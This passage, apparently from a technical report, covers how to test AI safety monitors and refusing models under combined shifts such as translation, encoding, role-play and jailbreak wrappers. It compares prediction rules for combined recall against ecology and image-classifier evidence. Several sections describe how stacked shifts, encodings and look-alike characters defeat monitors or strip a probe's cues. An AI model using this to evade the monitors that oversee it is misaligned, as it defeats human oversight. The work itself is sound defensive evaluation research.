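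Liess and colleagues explain this with a threshold model. In the model, each animal has one capacity for all kinds of stress, independent stresses add up, and the animal dies if the total exceeds its capacity. The model fitted the experiments better than the conventional rules, but it explained less than half of the variation, and the researchers had tuned the distribution of capacities to the same experiments. *Predicting the Combined Effects of Multiple Stressors and Stress Adaptation* later found that the model also did better than the conventional rules for a freshwater crustacean exposed to two pesticides at higher temperatures.

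Dey and Koops ran a broader comparison, using 121 experiments that had measured deaths under no stress, each of two stresses, and both. Their results show average errors and also how much the errors varied:

| Rule | Average error in predicted mortality | Standard deviation of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single stress | 12.9 points too low | 31.4 |
| Multiplication | 9.9 points too low | 31.3 |
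| Addition | 8.0 points too low | 31.9 |
| Hidden-scale addition | 5.7 points too high | 36.3 |

A death corresponds to a miss, so the simple rules would on average have overestimated recall. Hidden-scale addition had the smallest average error, but its errors varied the most. In 24% of the experiments, more animals died than any of the study's five rules predicted, and in 22%, fewer died than any of them predicted. These percentages come from crustaceans and don't carry over to monitors, but they are a reason not to trust a single rule's prediction for a single combination.

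Some direct evidence shows that safety classifiers can fail suddenly. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) trained a classifier on a language model's embeddings (the numbers that represent a text inside the model), froze it, and then altered the embeddings by increasing amounts, as a series of model updates might. Performance broke down at a sharp threshold instead of declining steadily. At the largest change, the classifier was right only 56% of the time when its confidence was 90%, so an operator could not have relied on its confidence as a warning. The classifier also ranked cases less accurately, which a uniform drop in scores would not cause.

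### Choosing a hidden scale

The threshold model is one reason to use the probit scale, and research on image classifiers offers some further support. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) assumes that image difficulty is normally distributed and that each classifier has a fixed level of skill. Under these assumptions, a classifier's accuracy on one test set is a linear function of its accuracy on another when both are converted to the probit scale. The argument compares many classifiers across two test sets, while a combined-shift test compares one monitor across several shifts, but both rely on normally distributed difficulty.

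That assumption can fail. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the linear relationship disappeared in datasets with spurious correlations, where an irrelevant feature happens to accompany the correct label. Monitors can depend on such features. For example, the probes that Wang and colleagues tested had learned to detect a commanding style of writing more than harm.

The probit rule also fails if a shift affects some requests much more than others. Suppose translation and role-play still lower scores by 1 on average, but each reduction varies across requests with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the other. Recall is then 76.0% under either shift alone and 50.0% under both. For the combination, the probit rule predicts 27.9%, multiplication 59.1% and addition 54.3%. Addition is closest, even though the shifts' effects on the score still add up.

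Whether two shifts interact therefore depends partly on the scale. In the original example, they interact in percentage points but not on the probit scale. *Discourse on measurement* makes the same point about memory experiments, in which two influences might have additive effects on the strength of a memory but appear to interact in the chance of recalling a word. The recall rates alone aren't enough to tell which description is right. A monitor's designers have one advantage over psychologists, because they can check how far each shift moves the raw scores.

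Some interactions appear on every scale that keeps values in the same order. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, gives the example of a gene that increases a trait in one environment and decreases it in another. Switching between such scales can't remove that reversal. Similarly, if a role-play raises a monitor's recall on English requests but lowers it on Swahili ones, the role-play and language shifts interact on any of these scales.

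### Dominance, reinforcement and cancellation

The effects of two shifts do not always add up, even in the underlying score. In a pattern called dominance, one shift does all the damage because it destroys the information that the other would have affected. Llama Guard 3 8B missed every harmful request in Morse code, so adding a role-play could hardly make it do worse. Similarly, when both harmful and benign prompts were in base64, the harmfulness score in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* no longer separated the two groups, so a second shift had no ranking left to damage. Image classifiers can also show dominance.

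In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that looks like dominance, but in a protected model rather than a monitor. They sent four models 100 harmful and 100 benign requests in plain text, then inside an attack template that announced an encoding, and then inside the same template with look-alike characters replacing the normal ones. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 93% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones, a gap of 83 points. The template alone cut the gap to 16 points, almost entirely because the model began refusing benign requests. Adding the look-alike characters cut it to −1. On Qwen2.5 7B, the template reduced the gap by only 2 points and the characters reduced it by another 25. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the characters without the template, so it is unclear how much the characters alone would have reduced Llama's gap.

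In reinforcement, one shift removes the cue that the monitor relied on under the other. For example, a monitor might flag a request if it finds either dangerous words or a commanding tone. If each cue is present in 90% of harmful requests, independently of the other, recall is 99%. Recall falls to 90% under a translation that hides only the words, and also under a role-play that hides only the tone. When both shifts are present, both cues are hidden and recall is zero. Addition predicts 81%, multiplication 82%, the probit scale 59% and the log-odds scale 45%. Even the hidden-scale rules fail, because each single-shift test measured recall with one cue still available.

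Real monitors probably mix cues less neatly, but they rely on surface features too. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested activation probes for harmful requests. The probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts. They also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. If a probe depends partly on threatening vocabulary, a shift that removes the vocabulary might do little harm until another shift removes the other cues the probe uses. A tester can check for this by finding which cues keep recall high under each isolated shift, then choosing a second shift that removes them.

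Shifts can also cancel. An encoding may lower recall by hiding a harmful request from the monitor, but also raise it by making the text look suspicious enough to flag. The harmfulness score in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* illustrates the second effect. When only the harmful prompts were encoded, the encoding itself revealed which prompts were harmful. The score's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89, and a simple statistic on the randomness of the characters did even better, at 0.997 or more.

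When two shifts have opposing effects that partly cancel, the combined result is easy to mistake for robustness. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Mistral 7B refused 37% of harmful requests in plain text, 60% inside the template and 91% when look-alike characters were added as well. If tested only on harmful requests, the model would have seemed to become safer with each shift. But its refusals of benign requests also rose, from 1% to 12% to 64%. The gap between the two refusal rates grew by 12 points with the template and then shrank by 21 with the characters, so the two effects partly cancelled.

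### Do isolated tests always overestimate reliability?

Testing shifts one at a time can make a monitor look more reliable than it is, depending on the prediction rule, the baseline and the direction of each shift.

The claim holds in the simple threshold model for the worst-shift rule and multiplication, which always overestimate combined recall if both shifts lower every harmful score by a fixed amount. Addition overestimates it only if the two isolated recalls add up to more than 100%. When they total less than 100%, the first shift has already pushed the most crowded part of the curve under the threshold, so the second has fewer requests left to affect. For example, a monitor with a baseline recall of 69.1% and a recall of 30.9% under either shift would still catch 6.7% under both, although addition predicts zero. Adding up losses is therefore most likely to mislead an operator when the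 monitor is strong at baseline and loses a little recall under each shift.

Under dominance, the worst-shift rule predicts combined recall exactly, while addition and multiplication usually predict too little. Under cancellation, combined recall can be higher than every rule predicts. The rules overestimate recall most under reinforcement, and recall measured under each shift alone can't distinguish reinforcement from dominance.

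Shifts that raise recall also change the usual order of the rules, and such shifts are common. Of the 16 monitors that Kramár and colleagues tested, 12 missed fewer harmful requests inside existing jailbreaks than in plain form. Because the jailbreaks and the automated red-team rewrites share a baseline, a tester can apply all the rules to them. The predictions below are for the untested combination, a rewritten request inside an existing jailbreak.

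| | Selected probe | Averaging linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on plain requests | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| Recall on existing jailbreaks | 97.6% | 29.5% |
| Recall on red-team rewrites | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Worst-shift prediction | 57.5% | 29.5% |
| Multiplication | 61.4% | 17.9% |
| Addition | 63.7% | 0% |
| Probit scale | 78.8% | 5.8% |
| Log-odds scale | 83.7% | 6.8% |

The worst-shift rule gives the highest predicted recall for the averaging probe, as it does whenever both shifts lower recall. It gives the lowest for the selected probe, because the other rules include the increase in recall from the jailbreak. That increase may not carry over to the combined shift, since the jailbreaks may help the probe by looking like attacks, and a narrative rewrite might remove that appearance.

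A tester should also apply the same rules to the false positive rate and compare those predictions with results on benign cases with both shifts applied. Results for a whole deployed system may differ from those for the monitor alone. None of the four models Zhang and colleagues tested could read base64, so an attacker who added that encoding might get past a monitor and still receive no useful answer.

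No rule is right for every pattern, so Dey and Koops recommend predicting a range from several plausible rules. In their simulations of 250,000 pairs of stresses, the median gap between the highest and lowest predictions was 44 percentage points, and no rule was always the most cautious. A tester can narrow the range by examining raw scores or by ruling out a pattern on other evidence, such as an encoding that the monitor cannot read at all. The operator needs to measure the cell if the range still includes both acceptable and unacceptable recall, as the selected probe's range of 57.5% to 83.7% might.

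## What image-recognition experiments found about combined shifts

Researchers in image recognition have studied combined shifts more systematically than anyone working on monitors. A photograph can be dark, blurry and tilted at the same time, and a computer can easily apply each change to thousands of labelled pictures, so researchers can test many combinations. Their experiments used image classifiers, not monitors or the models that monitors protect, but they tested the prediction rules on a much larger scale than any monitor study has.

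### When one shift dominates

In the largest of these studies, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, trained more than 100,000 models. They used datasets in which each picture has labels for several attributes. In dSprites, for example, the classifier must say whether a picture shows a square, an ellipse or a heart, while the object's colour, the background colour and the object's size also vary. By choosing which pictures to train on, Jeon and colleagues created three kinds of shift:

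- spurious correlation, where almost all the training squares are red, the ellipses yellow and the hearts blue, with 1% exceptions;
- under-represented values, where the training set has very few red objects;
- unseen values, where it has no blue objects at all.

Every combination of attributes was equally common in the test pictures. Jeon and colleagues tested each shift alone, each pair, and all three together. Assigning the shifts to different attributes gave 33 training sets per dataset, or 165 across five datasets. Three real-world collections (wildlife photographs, satellite images and tumour slides) brought the total to 168 pairs of training and test data. They evaluated 26 methods, including ordinary neural networks, training techniques designed for a single shift, and general-purpose models such as GPT-4o.

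Combined shifts were harder than single ones on average, and accuracy tended to fall as the number of shifts rose. The exception was spurious correlation, where adding either under-represented or unseen values barely reduced accuracy further. Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, and was harder even than those other two combined.

This is dominance, in which one shift causes all the loss in accuracy. A likely reason is that a classifier trained on red squares and blue hearts learns to use colour and ignore shape, so it hardly matters whether purple backgrounds appeared in training. Some of the dominance may also be a floor effect. A classifier that uses only colour still gets a third of the dSprites test pictures right by chance, so if spurious correlation alone had brought accuracy close to that level, the other shifts could not have lowered it much further.

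Jeon and colleagues couldn't keep the training sets the same size across shifts in every dataset, so the comparison between shifts rests mainly on dSprites and on CelebA, a set of face photographs. In Shapes3D, for example, they had 65 training pictures for spurious correlation and 624 for under-represented values. They also never combined two spurious correlations, which would have been the closest test of reinforcement, where one shift removes the cue that the other left intact.

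Methods that helped against one shift tended to help against the others, even if they were designed for a single kind. Randomly altering the training pictures in simple ways worked better than most of the specialised techniques. One such scheme, RandAugment, averaged 71.5% accuracy across all the shifts, compared with 62.4% for a standard network, ResNet18. Starting from a ResNet18 already trained on a large general collection of photographs raised the average to 81.5%.

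The general-purpose models averaged 82% on the five controlled datasets but only 32% on the three real-world ones. Their scores also depended on how the question was worded. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about pictures, scored from 49% to 86% on dSprites with different wordings. Prompted monitors work similarly, so a combined-shift test of one should keep the policy prompt the same in every cell.

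### When damage accumulates

An earlier experiment found no such dominance. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, trained networks on clean pictures and on pictures with one of six corruptions: changed contrast, blur, random noisy pixels, inverted colours, a quarter turn, or a swirl. They tested the networks on 160 combinations, unseen in training, of two to six of these corruptions. They did this with handwritten characters (47 classes), everyday objects (10 classes) and faces (388 people).

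The order in which corruptions are applied can change the resulting image, so Mason and colleagues counted each order as a separate combination and used a sample of the longer combinations. The last column below describes the networks they trained with conventional methods.

| Corruptions per picture | Possible ordered combinations | Combinations tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | Close to accuracy on clean pictures |
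| 2 | 30 | 30 | Far above chance, but always below accuracy on clean pictures |
| 3 | 120 | 40 | Fairly good, but lower than for two |
| 4 | 360 | 30 | Lower than for three |
| 5 | 720 | 30 | Rarely above chance |
| 6 | 720 | 30 | Rarely above chance |

The single-corruption results gave almost no sign of this collapse. Suppose a network is 90% accurate on clean pictures and 88% accurate under each of the six corruptions alone. For all six together, the worst-shift rule predicts 88% accuracy, multiplication 79%, addition 78%, the probit scale 74% and the log-odds scale 72%. Chance accuracy in these experiments was between 0.3% and 10%. All these predictions are far too high because the networks had trained on each corruption separately, which removed most of the accuracy loss under single corruptions but did not teach the networks to handle combinations.

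Monitor developers are likely to create the same situation. If they add translated requests and jailbroken requests to the training data as separate sets, the monitor will probably do very well when tested on each alone, but those results will be weak evidence of how well it handles translated jailbreaks.

Accuracy fell partly because each extra corruption makes a picture harder for anyone to recognise. A face that is blurred, swirled, inverted and covered in noise may no longer contain enough information to identify the person. Without human accuracy on the same pictures, it is hard to tell how much of the collapse at five or six corruptions was due to weaknesses in the network. The results for two corruptions are better evidence of such weaknesses. Colour inversion and a quarter turn are both reversible, yet no conventionally trained network was as accurate on any pair of corruptions as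 it was on clean pictures.

These results probably differ from Jeon and colleagues' because the shifts are of a different kind. A classifier trained on a spurious correlation learns to ignore the relevant feature, so damage to other features adds little. Blur and noise each remove some of the evidence the classifier uses, so their effects can build up. A tester who suspects that one shift dominates in a monitor should therefore have a reason specific to those shifts, such as an encoding the monitor can't read.

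### Why ignoring each corruption wasn't enough

A natural remedy is to train a network to keep its internal representation of a picture the same under any corruption, a property called invariance. Mason and colleagues encouraged this with a contrastive loss, a training objective that makes representations of the same picture under different corruptions more similar and those of different pictures less similar. Accuracy on combinations of corruptions improved only slightly.

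To find out why, they gave each artificial neuron near the network's output two scores. The first measures how similarly the neuron responds to the single corruptions, and the second how closely its response to a combination matches its response to the nearest single corruption. Both run from 0 to 1. They give an example of a neuron that responds most strongly to one class of object:

| Picture | Neuron's response |
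|---|---|
| Clean | 1.000 |
| Changed contrast | 0.998 |
| Blur | 0.955 |
| Changed contrast and blur | 0.638 |

The first score is 1 − (1.000 − 0.955), or 0.955, so the neuron looks almost perfectly invariant. The second is 1 − (0.955 − 0.638), or 0.683, because the response drops by about a third when both changes are present.

Across the handwritten-character tests, the first score had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on combinations, while the second had a strong one. The other datasets mostly showed the same pattern. One exception was conventional training on the everyday objects, where the first score correlated positively with accuracy. This correlation disappeared when the researchers added the contrastive loss. The experiment shows that invariance to single corruptions is a poor predictor of performance on combinations. It doesn't rule out that a much more invariant network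 would do better, because the contrastive loss increased invariance only a little.

Mason and colleagues suggest that this happens because training for invariance assumes the training conditions are a fair sample of those the network will meet later, and single corruptions are not a fair sample of combinations. A developer testing a monitor might check that an activation probe's scores barely change when a request is in Swahili and, separately, when it is inside a role-play. Those checks test each change alone, as the first score does. To measure the second score, the developer would need requests with both changes.

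Using a separate module to correct each corruption gave the highest average accuracy in every comparison except pairs of corruptions on faces. Mason and colleagues trained a network on clean pictures and froze it. For each corruption, they then trained a small module to turn the network's internal representation of a corrupted picture into its representation of the clean version. When a test picture had several corruptions, they applied the matching modules one after another.

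The advantage is less reliable than the main results suggest. The researchers ran each dataset with three random starting points and chose the most instructive run for those results. With another starting point, the modular network did much worse on faces, largely because the training procedure had put the modules at different depths in the network. The method also requires someone to label the corruptions in each picture.

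A text monitor could use a similar design, with one component that decodes base64 and another that translates Swahili before the text goes to a classifier. The monitor would have to detect which components a message needed and in what order, and an attacker would have a strong incentive to make that difficult.

### Pairs of natural shifts and combined attacks

In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) tested classifiers on photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, with two changes applied to each photograph. An ordinary classifier got 53.3% right when the photographs were bright and snowy, 50.3% when they were bright and foggy, 13.6% when they were bright with low contrast, and 8.4% when they were foggy with low contrast. Both of the worst results involved low contrast, which may have caused most of the errors by itself. The single-shift tests used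 a different training setup, so we can't tell from these results whether low contrast was mainly responsible or the two changes interacted.

Robey and colleagues also found a way to train for combined shifts without collecting examples of them. They trained one image-altering model for each shift, applied one model to the output of another, and trained the classifier on the results. Accuracy rose from 13.6% to 49.9% on bright, low-contrast photographs and from 8.4% to 23.2% on foggy, low-contrast ones. It rose by only 5 to 9 points on the other two pairs of shifts. These classifiers had an advantage over Mason and colleagues' networks because they were trained on simulated combinations.

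Unlike those experiments, *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) lets an attacker choose the changes to make the classifier fail. The attack combines tiny changes to individual pixels with shifts in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, and searches for the most damaging strength of each change and the most damaging order. Optimising the order raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10, the set of everyday objects that Mason and colleagues also used, and 7% on ImageNet, compared with a random order.

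*CARBEN* (2022), a public leaderboard for such attacks, gives enough figures to check the prediction rules. It lists each classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures, under AutoAttack (a standard set of pixel-level attacks), under semantic attacks (its term for the other kinds of change), and under the full combination. Two of the classifiers below had trained on combined attacks, and the third only on pixel changes.

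| Accuracy | WideResNet, combined training | ResNet50, combined training | ResNet50, pixel training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 85.4% | 60.0% | 62.4% |
| AutoAttack | 41.9% | 20.9% | 28.9% |
| Semantic attacks | 70.3% | 36.2% | 9.0% |
| Full combination, measured | 21.7% | 11.7% | 3.1% |
| Worst-shift prediction | 41.9% | 20.9% | 9.0% |
| Multiplication | 34.5% | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Addition | 26.9% | 0% | 0% |
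| Probit scale | 23.5% | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| Log-odds scale | 22.7% | 9.1% | 2.4% |

The worst-shift rule overestimated accuracy for all three classifiers, by 20 points for the WideResNet. Multiplication overestimated it by 13 points for the WideResNet but by only about one point for the other two. The log-odds estimate was within three points for all three. Addition gave an estimate that was too high for the WideResNet and too low for the other two, as the threshold model of monitor scores predicts when isolated results are poor.

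Three classifiers are too few to recommend the log-odds scale for monitors. The isolated and combined attacks also don't match exactly, because AutoAttack is probably stronger than the pixel-level part of the combination. With a matching isolated attack, predicted accuracy would be higher, so the worst-shift rule and multiplication would overestimate accuracy by more.

### Using pairs to predict larger combinations

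Recent work confirms that accuracy falls as changes accumulate, and shows that tests of single changes and pairs can together predict much of what happens with three or four. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tested four image classifiers and one text classifier. The text classifier judges whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, and the researchers altered the questions with synonyms, typos, contractions and punctuation. As they applied more changes at once, accuracy fell on average and varied more from one combination to another.

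The researchers gave each change five levels of severity, plus a level at which it was absent. Three changes therefore produce 216 combinations, 91 of which involve at most two changes. They trained a random forest, a standard statistical model built from many decision trees, on the results for those 91 and used it to predict the other 125. For at least 90% of all 216 combinations, the prediction was within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy. This somewhat overstates how well the method predicts new combinations, because it includes the 91 used for training. For combinations with all three changes at medium to high severity, which were not in the training data, the average error was as much as 10.9 points.

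The paper is inconsistent about the direction of these errors. It defines the error as predicted minus measured accuracy but describes positive errors as underestimates. The direction matters for safety, so an operator who adopted the method would need to check whether it tends to overestimate a monitor's recall.

Arif and colleagues also propose a simpler rule for changes that act independently, which is to multiply the accuracies under each one. Unlike the multiplication rule for monitors, it doesn't divide by the baseline. The text classifier's baseline accuracy was 91.2%, so the rule would predict 83.2% for a pair of changes that had no effect, and a statistical test might then show an interaction that doesn't exist. Testers who borrow the rule should multiply survival ratios instead of accuracies.

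A companion study, *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), measured all 1,296 combinations of four changes on each of four benchmarks, one of images, one of text and two of code generation. The aim was to find the combinations that did the most damage for a given resemblance to the original input. On the Quora questions, with resemblance measured by overlapping characters, 13 combinations met this standard, and 2 of them were single changes. Testing changes one at a time would have missed the other 11, which were 7 pairs, 2 triples and 2 with all four changes.

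However, single changes make up only 20 of the 1,296 combinations, so they were still much more likely than larger combinations to be among the 13, which is some reason to test them first. The same study found that resemblance to the original doesn't fall steadily as the number of changes rises. Two severe changes can distort an input more than four mild ones, so the number of shifts is a poor measure of how demanding a combined test is.

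### What carries over to text monitors

The finding that transfers best to text monitors is that a model can do well on single shifts and still fail on their combinations, especially when developers have trained it on each shift separately. This happened with several kinds of network and dataset, and the mechanism doesn't depend on pictures. The specific accuracies don't transfer, because Mason and colleagues used fairly small networks that had seen only their own training pictures, whereas the language models behind most text monitors have already been trained on text in many languages, some encodings and perhaps some jailbreaks. Jeon and colleagues found that earlier training helped, so these language models may handle a pair of shifts better than those networks did.

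Image experiments are also simpler to score. A classifier that chooses among ten objects picks the one with the highest score, so there is no threshold that could be wrong, and guessing is only about 10% accurate. Testing every class reveals whether the classifier always gives the same answer. To check this for a monitor, testers have to add shifted benign cases.

The correct label is easier to preserve when altering images than when altering requests to an AI model. A blurred photograph of a dog keeps its label as long as people can still recognise the dog. But translating a harmful request, turning it into a story and encoding it may remove the detail that made it harmful, so a monitor might be right to let it through. The image experiments also have no equivalent of the model that the monitor protects, which must understand a request before it can help.

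Most of the image studies report averages over combinations that the researchers chose in advance. These averages suit natural shifts, such as fog in front of a car's camera, better than they suit attacks. Hsiung and colleagues' attack models misuse more closely, but it uses the classifier's inner workings to calculate the most damaging changes, and attackers on a commercial system usually can't see those workings.

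The order in which shifts are applied matters for both images and text, and probably more for text. Blurring a noisy picture gives a different result from adding noise to a blurred one, but both results are still pictures. With text, one order can be meaningless. A tester can translate a request into Swahili and then encode it in base64, but can't encode it first and then translate the resulting string. Even when both orders work, they can test a monitor differently. Putting an encoded request inside a role-play leaves the story readable, while encoding the whole role-play hides the story too. The definition of each cell should therefore specify the order.

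## Building combined test cases that remain valid

A combined test case starts as a plain request and goes through two or more changes, any of which can damage it. If a change removes what made the request harmful, the test will wrongly count a miss when the monitor doesn't flag it. If a tester encodes only the harmful requests, a monitor can get a perfect score just by detecting the encoding. Testers can avoid most of these errors by working in a fixed order. They choose the shifts, finalize the base requests, apply the shifts, check that the meaning survives, check that the protected model can still read the result, and then put benign requests through the same changes.

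### Choosing shifts and base requests

The operator's own traffic is the best guide to natural shifts, because it shows which languages, lengths and formats users send and how often they occur together. For attacks, the tester needs a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what they want and what they can do. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, 20 of which came from professional red teams and from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for working attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses 67 jailbreak components, collected mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. FAR.AI's testers rewrote most of these components because developers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely.

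Every cell should use the same base requests, so that differences between cells reflect the shifts. The harm should also lie in the information requested, not only in a stated motive, because a role-play or a rewrite can easily remove the motive by accident. For example, a question about how to get a gun for an attack becomes an ordinary question if the attack is no longer mentioned. Timm and colleagues wrote 180 technical requests to meet this standard. Two outside experts rated each one on whether it was feasible, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary dual use, and whether someone could reword it in innocent terms without changing its content. The experts agreed less on chemistry and explosives than on other subjects, so some labels were uncertain even before any shift.

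If a developer will use some of the cases to train the monitor or set its threshold, the tester should split the base requests into development and test sets before altering them. Otherwise, the test set may include the Swahili version of a request used in training.

### Applying the shifts

Let T be translation, E encoding, R placement in a role-play, and x the base request. The apprentice's letter with the encoded bread recipe is then R(E(T(x))). Zhu and colleagues use the same notation for their cases. They format a question, encode it if the jailbreak uses a cipher, and insert the result into the jailbreak's template.

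The record for each case should include the order of the changes and every setting, such as the language, encoding and template version. It should also include where each change goes in the input, since Timm and colleagues place components in the system prompt, earlier turns, the user's message or tool outputs. The intermediate versions, T(x) and E(T(x)), are worth keeping because they show which step damaged a request and can serve as cases in the cells with fewer shifts.

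Each case also needs a permanent identifier. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, the researchers' software resumed interrupted runs by counting the saved results. After a short pilot run, it attached old results to the wrong requests in five of twelve sets of attacks, affecting 240 model answers and 320 monitor scores. The researchers found the error, regenerated the data and reached the same conclusions. Someone testing dozens of cells could easily make the same mistake and never notice.

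### Checking that the request keeps its meaning

Software can check a reversible encoding by decoding it and comparing the result with the original, but checking a translation or a story requires judgement. Suppose the base request asks for a sourdough recipe with quantities and oven temperatures, and the rewritten version is a story in which a baker's apprentice describes the smell of her master's bread. The topic is the same, but an answer to the rewritten version would no longer help anyone bake a loaf.

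*DARWIN* (2026) used GPT-4o to make this comparison. It told the model to count a disguised prompt as preserving the original only if the prompt kept the requested action, the intended outcome and all essential targets and constraints. Partial or ambiguous cases counted as not preserved. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) uses two five-point scales, one for how closely the new prompt keeps the original intent and one for how harmful the new prompt is by itself. Separate scores are useful because a rewrite can change one harmful request into a different one, which would keep the label correct but make the comparison between cells unfair.

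Language-model judges can themselves fail under a shift, so it is safer to have them read the text before it is encoded and to have people check a sample. A transformation can also add features unrelated to meaning. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, machine translations into Japanese resembled one another so closely that the harmfulness score ranked benign prompts above harmful ones.

A request damaged in one cell should be removed from all of them. If 30 of 200 requests lose their meaning under the combined shift, the tester should compare all the cells on the other 170. Comparing 200 plain requests with 170 altered ones would mix the effect of the shifts with the effect of using a different set of requests. The tester should also report the 30 removed requests, because requests that depend on precise detail are probably the most likely to lose their meaning.

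### Checking that the protected model can read it

A request can keep its meaning and still be unreadable to the protected model, so a tester has to check that the model can read it. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) show why in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*. They applied the same letter-substitution rule to harmful requests and to benign questions from three standard benchmarks, then tested GPT-4.1 mini before and after fine-tuning it on transformed text.

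| GPT-4.1 mini | Benign questions correct, plain | Benign questions correct, transformed | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 79–91% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning | 63–89% | 53–90% | 13.3% | 74.3% |

The original model couldn't read the transformed text, so without the benign questions it would have seemed perfectly safe under the transformation. Some of the fine-tuning data was harmful, which might have caused part of the increase. But when Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B only on benign transformed text, it still gave harmful answers to 40.3% of transformed requests, compared with 1.7% of plain ones. Fine-tuning isn't always necessary. Gemini 3 Flash learned the rule from examples in the prompt, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%.

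These results concern protected models, but they also affect how to interpret results for monitors. For example, the harmfulness score that failed on base64 in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* comes from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that couldn't read base64 when Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested them. The monitor did fail, but an attacker probably couldn't exploit that failure because the model couldn't read the encoded request.

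In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked each case individually. They reworded school maths problems to involve subjects such as bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse them. They then reworded each problem again to involve equally odd but harmless subjects, such as unicorns. They kept a problem only if the model solved the unicorn version, which suggested that the rewording had preserved the problem and that the strangeness alone did not stop the model from solving it. Someone testing monitors could similarly pair each harmful request with a closely matched benign one whose answer is easy to check, and apply the same shifts to both.

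The benign question should be easy, because a model may understand a request well enough to do harm without being able to solve a hard problem. When Li and colleagues inserted random errors into 20% of the transformed text, Llama 3 8B answered 2% to 10% of the benign benchmark questions correctly but still gave harmful answers to 60.7% of harmful requests. A tester who used those benchmarks to check readability would have thrown out many working attacks. If the model gives real harmful help, the case is readable even if the model failed the benign question.

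### Benign cases with the same shifts

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* gives the clearest evidence that benign requests need the same changes as harmful ones. With only the harmful prompts encoded, the harmfulness score appeared to work fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89, but this fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 when the benign prompts were encoded too. Character entropy, a simple statistic that ignores meaning, nearly solved the one-sided test. It measures how evenly a text uses its characters and equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each character's share of the text. On the same prompts without encoding, its AUROC was only 0.513. Two of the three encodings were letter-substitution ciphers, which can't change character entropy by themselves because they only swap one letter for another. The ciphered prompts must therefore have differed from the plain ones in some other way, perhaps through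 added instructions. Any such additions need to be made to the benign prompts as well.

Jailbreak templates create the same shortcut. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 78% of harmless but provocative prompts when they appeared inside a jailbreak template. Training it on such prompts, labelled safe, cut this to zero, and it still flagged every harmful prompt, with or without the template. A test of harmful cases alone would have given both versions of the detector the same perfect score. However, the fix failed at one of two places in a model of a different design.

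The benign set should also include requests that share the topic and vocabulary of the harmful ones. *SelfGuard* (2026) presents a monitor for text and images, and tests it and three others on benign inputs chosen to resemble attacks. SelfGuard flagged 6.9% of harmless role-plays, while another monitor, JailDAM, flagged 34.0%. But SelfGuard also flagged 18.3% of harmless prompts with alarming words, so a benign set of role-plays about gardening would have understated its false positive rate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) cites earlier work in which activation probes had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.69 on pairs of harmful and benign prompts about the same topic.

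### Which attacks does the monitor catch?

A monitor can flag many harmful requests and still prevent little harm if the protected model would have refused most of them anyway. To check for this, the tester has to run the protected model without the monitor and record which attacks succeed, meaning that the model gives real help. Recall on successful attacks is the share of these attacks that the monitor flags.

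*Measuring the Wrong Thing* did this in a crossed experiment with 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. It tested each request in plain form and inside one of five jailbreak wrappers, such as a fictional role-play or a claim of official authority. Each wrapper appeared equally often with harmful and benign requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered all the harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3 judged whether its answers were harmful.

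The wrappers raised the share of harmful requests that obtained harmful answers from 0.05 to 0.27. They also lowered the monitor's AUROC from 0.936 to 0.803, so the monitor became less reliable just as the requests became more dangerous. The average scores show how this happened. If μ is the average score in a cell, the interaction between harm and wrapping is

(μ for wrapped harmful − μ for wrapped benign) − (μ for plain harmful − μ for plain benign)

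and its value was −0.257. From the published effects, the gap between harmful and benign requests was about 0.65 in plain form and 0.39 inside a wrapper. Wrapping lowered harmful scores by about 0.22 and barely changed benign ones.

The researchers then set a threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts, which flagged 5.7% in a separate check. The results for the 100 wrapped harmful requests were:

| Result without the monitor | Requests | Flagged | Recall |
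|---|---|---|---|
| Attack failed | 73 | 31 | 42.5% |
| Attack succeeded | 27 | 4 | 14.8% |
| All | 100 | 35 | 35.0% |

The monitor stopped four of the 27 successful attacks, while an operator who knew only the 35% recall might have expected it to stop about nine. Four is still about 2.6 times as many as random blocking with the same false positive rate would have stopped.

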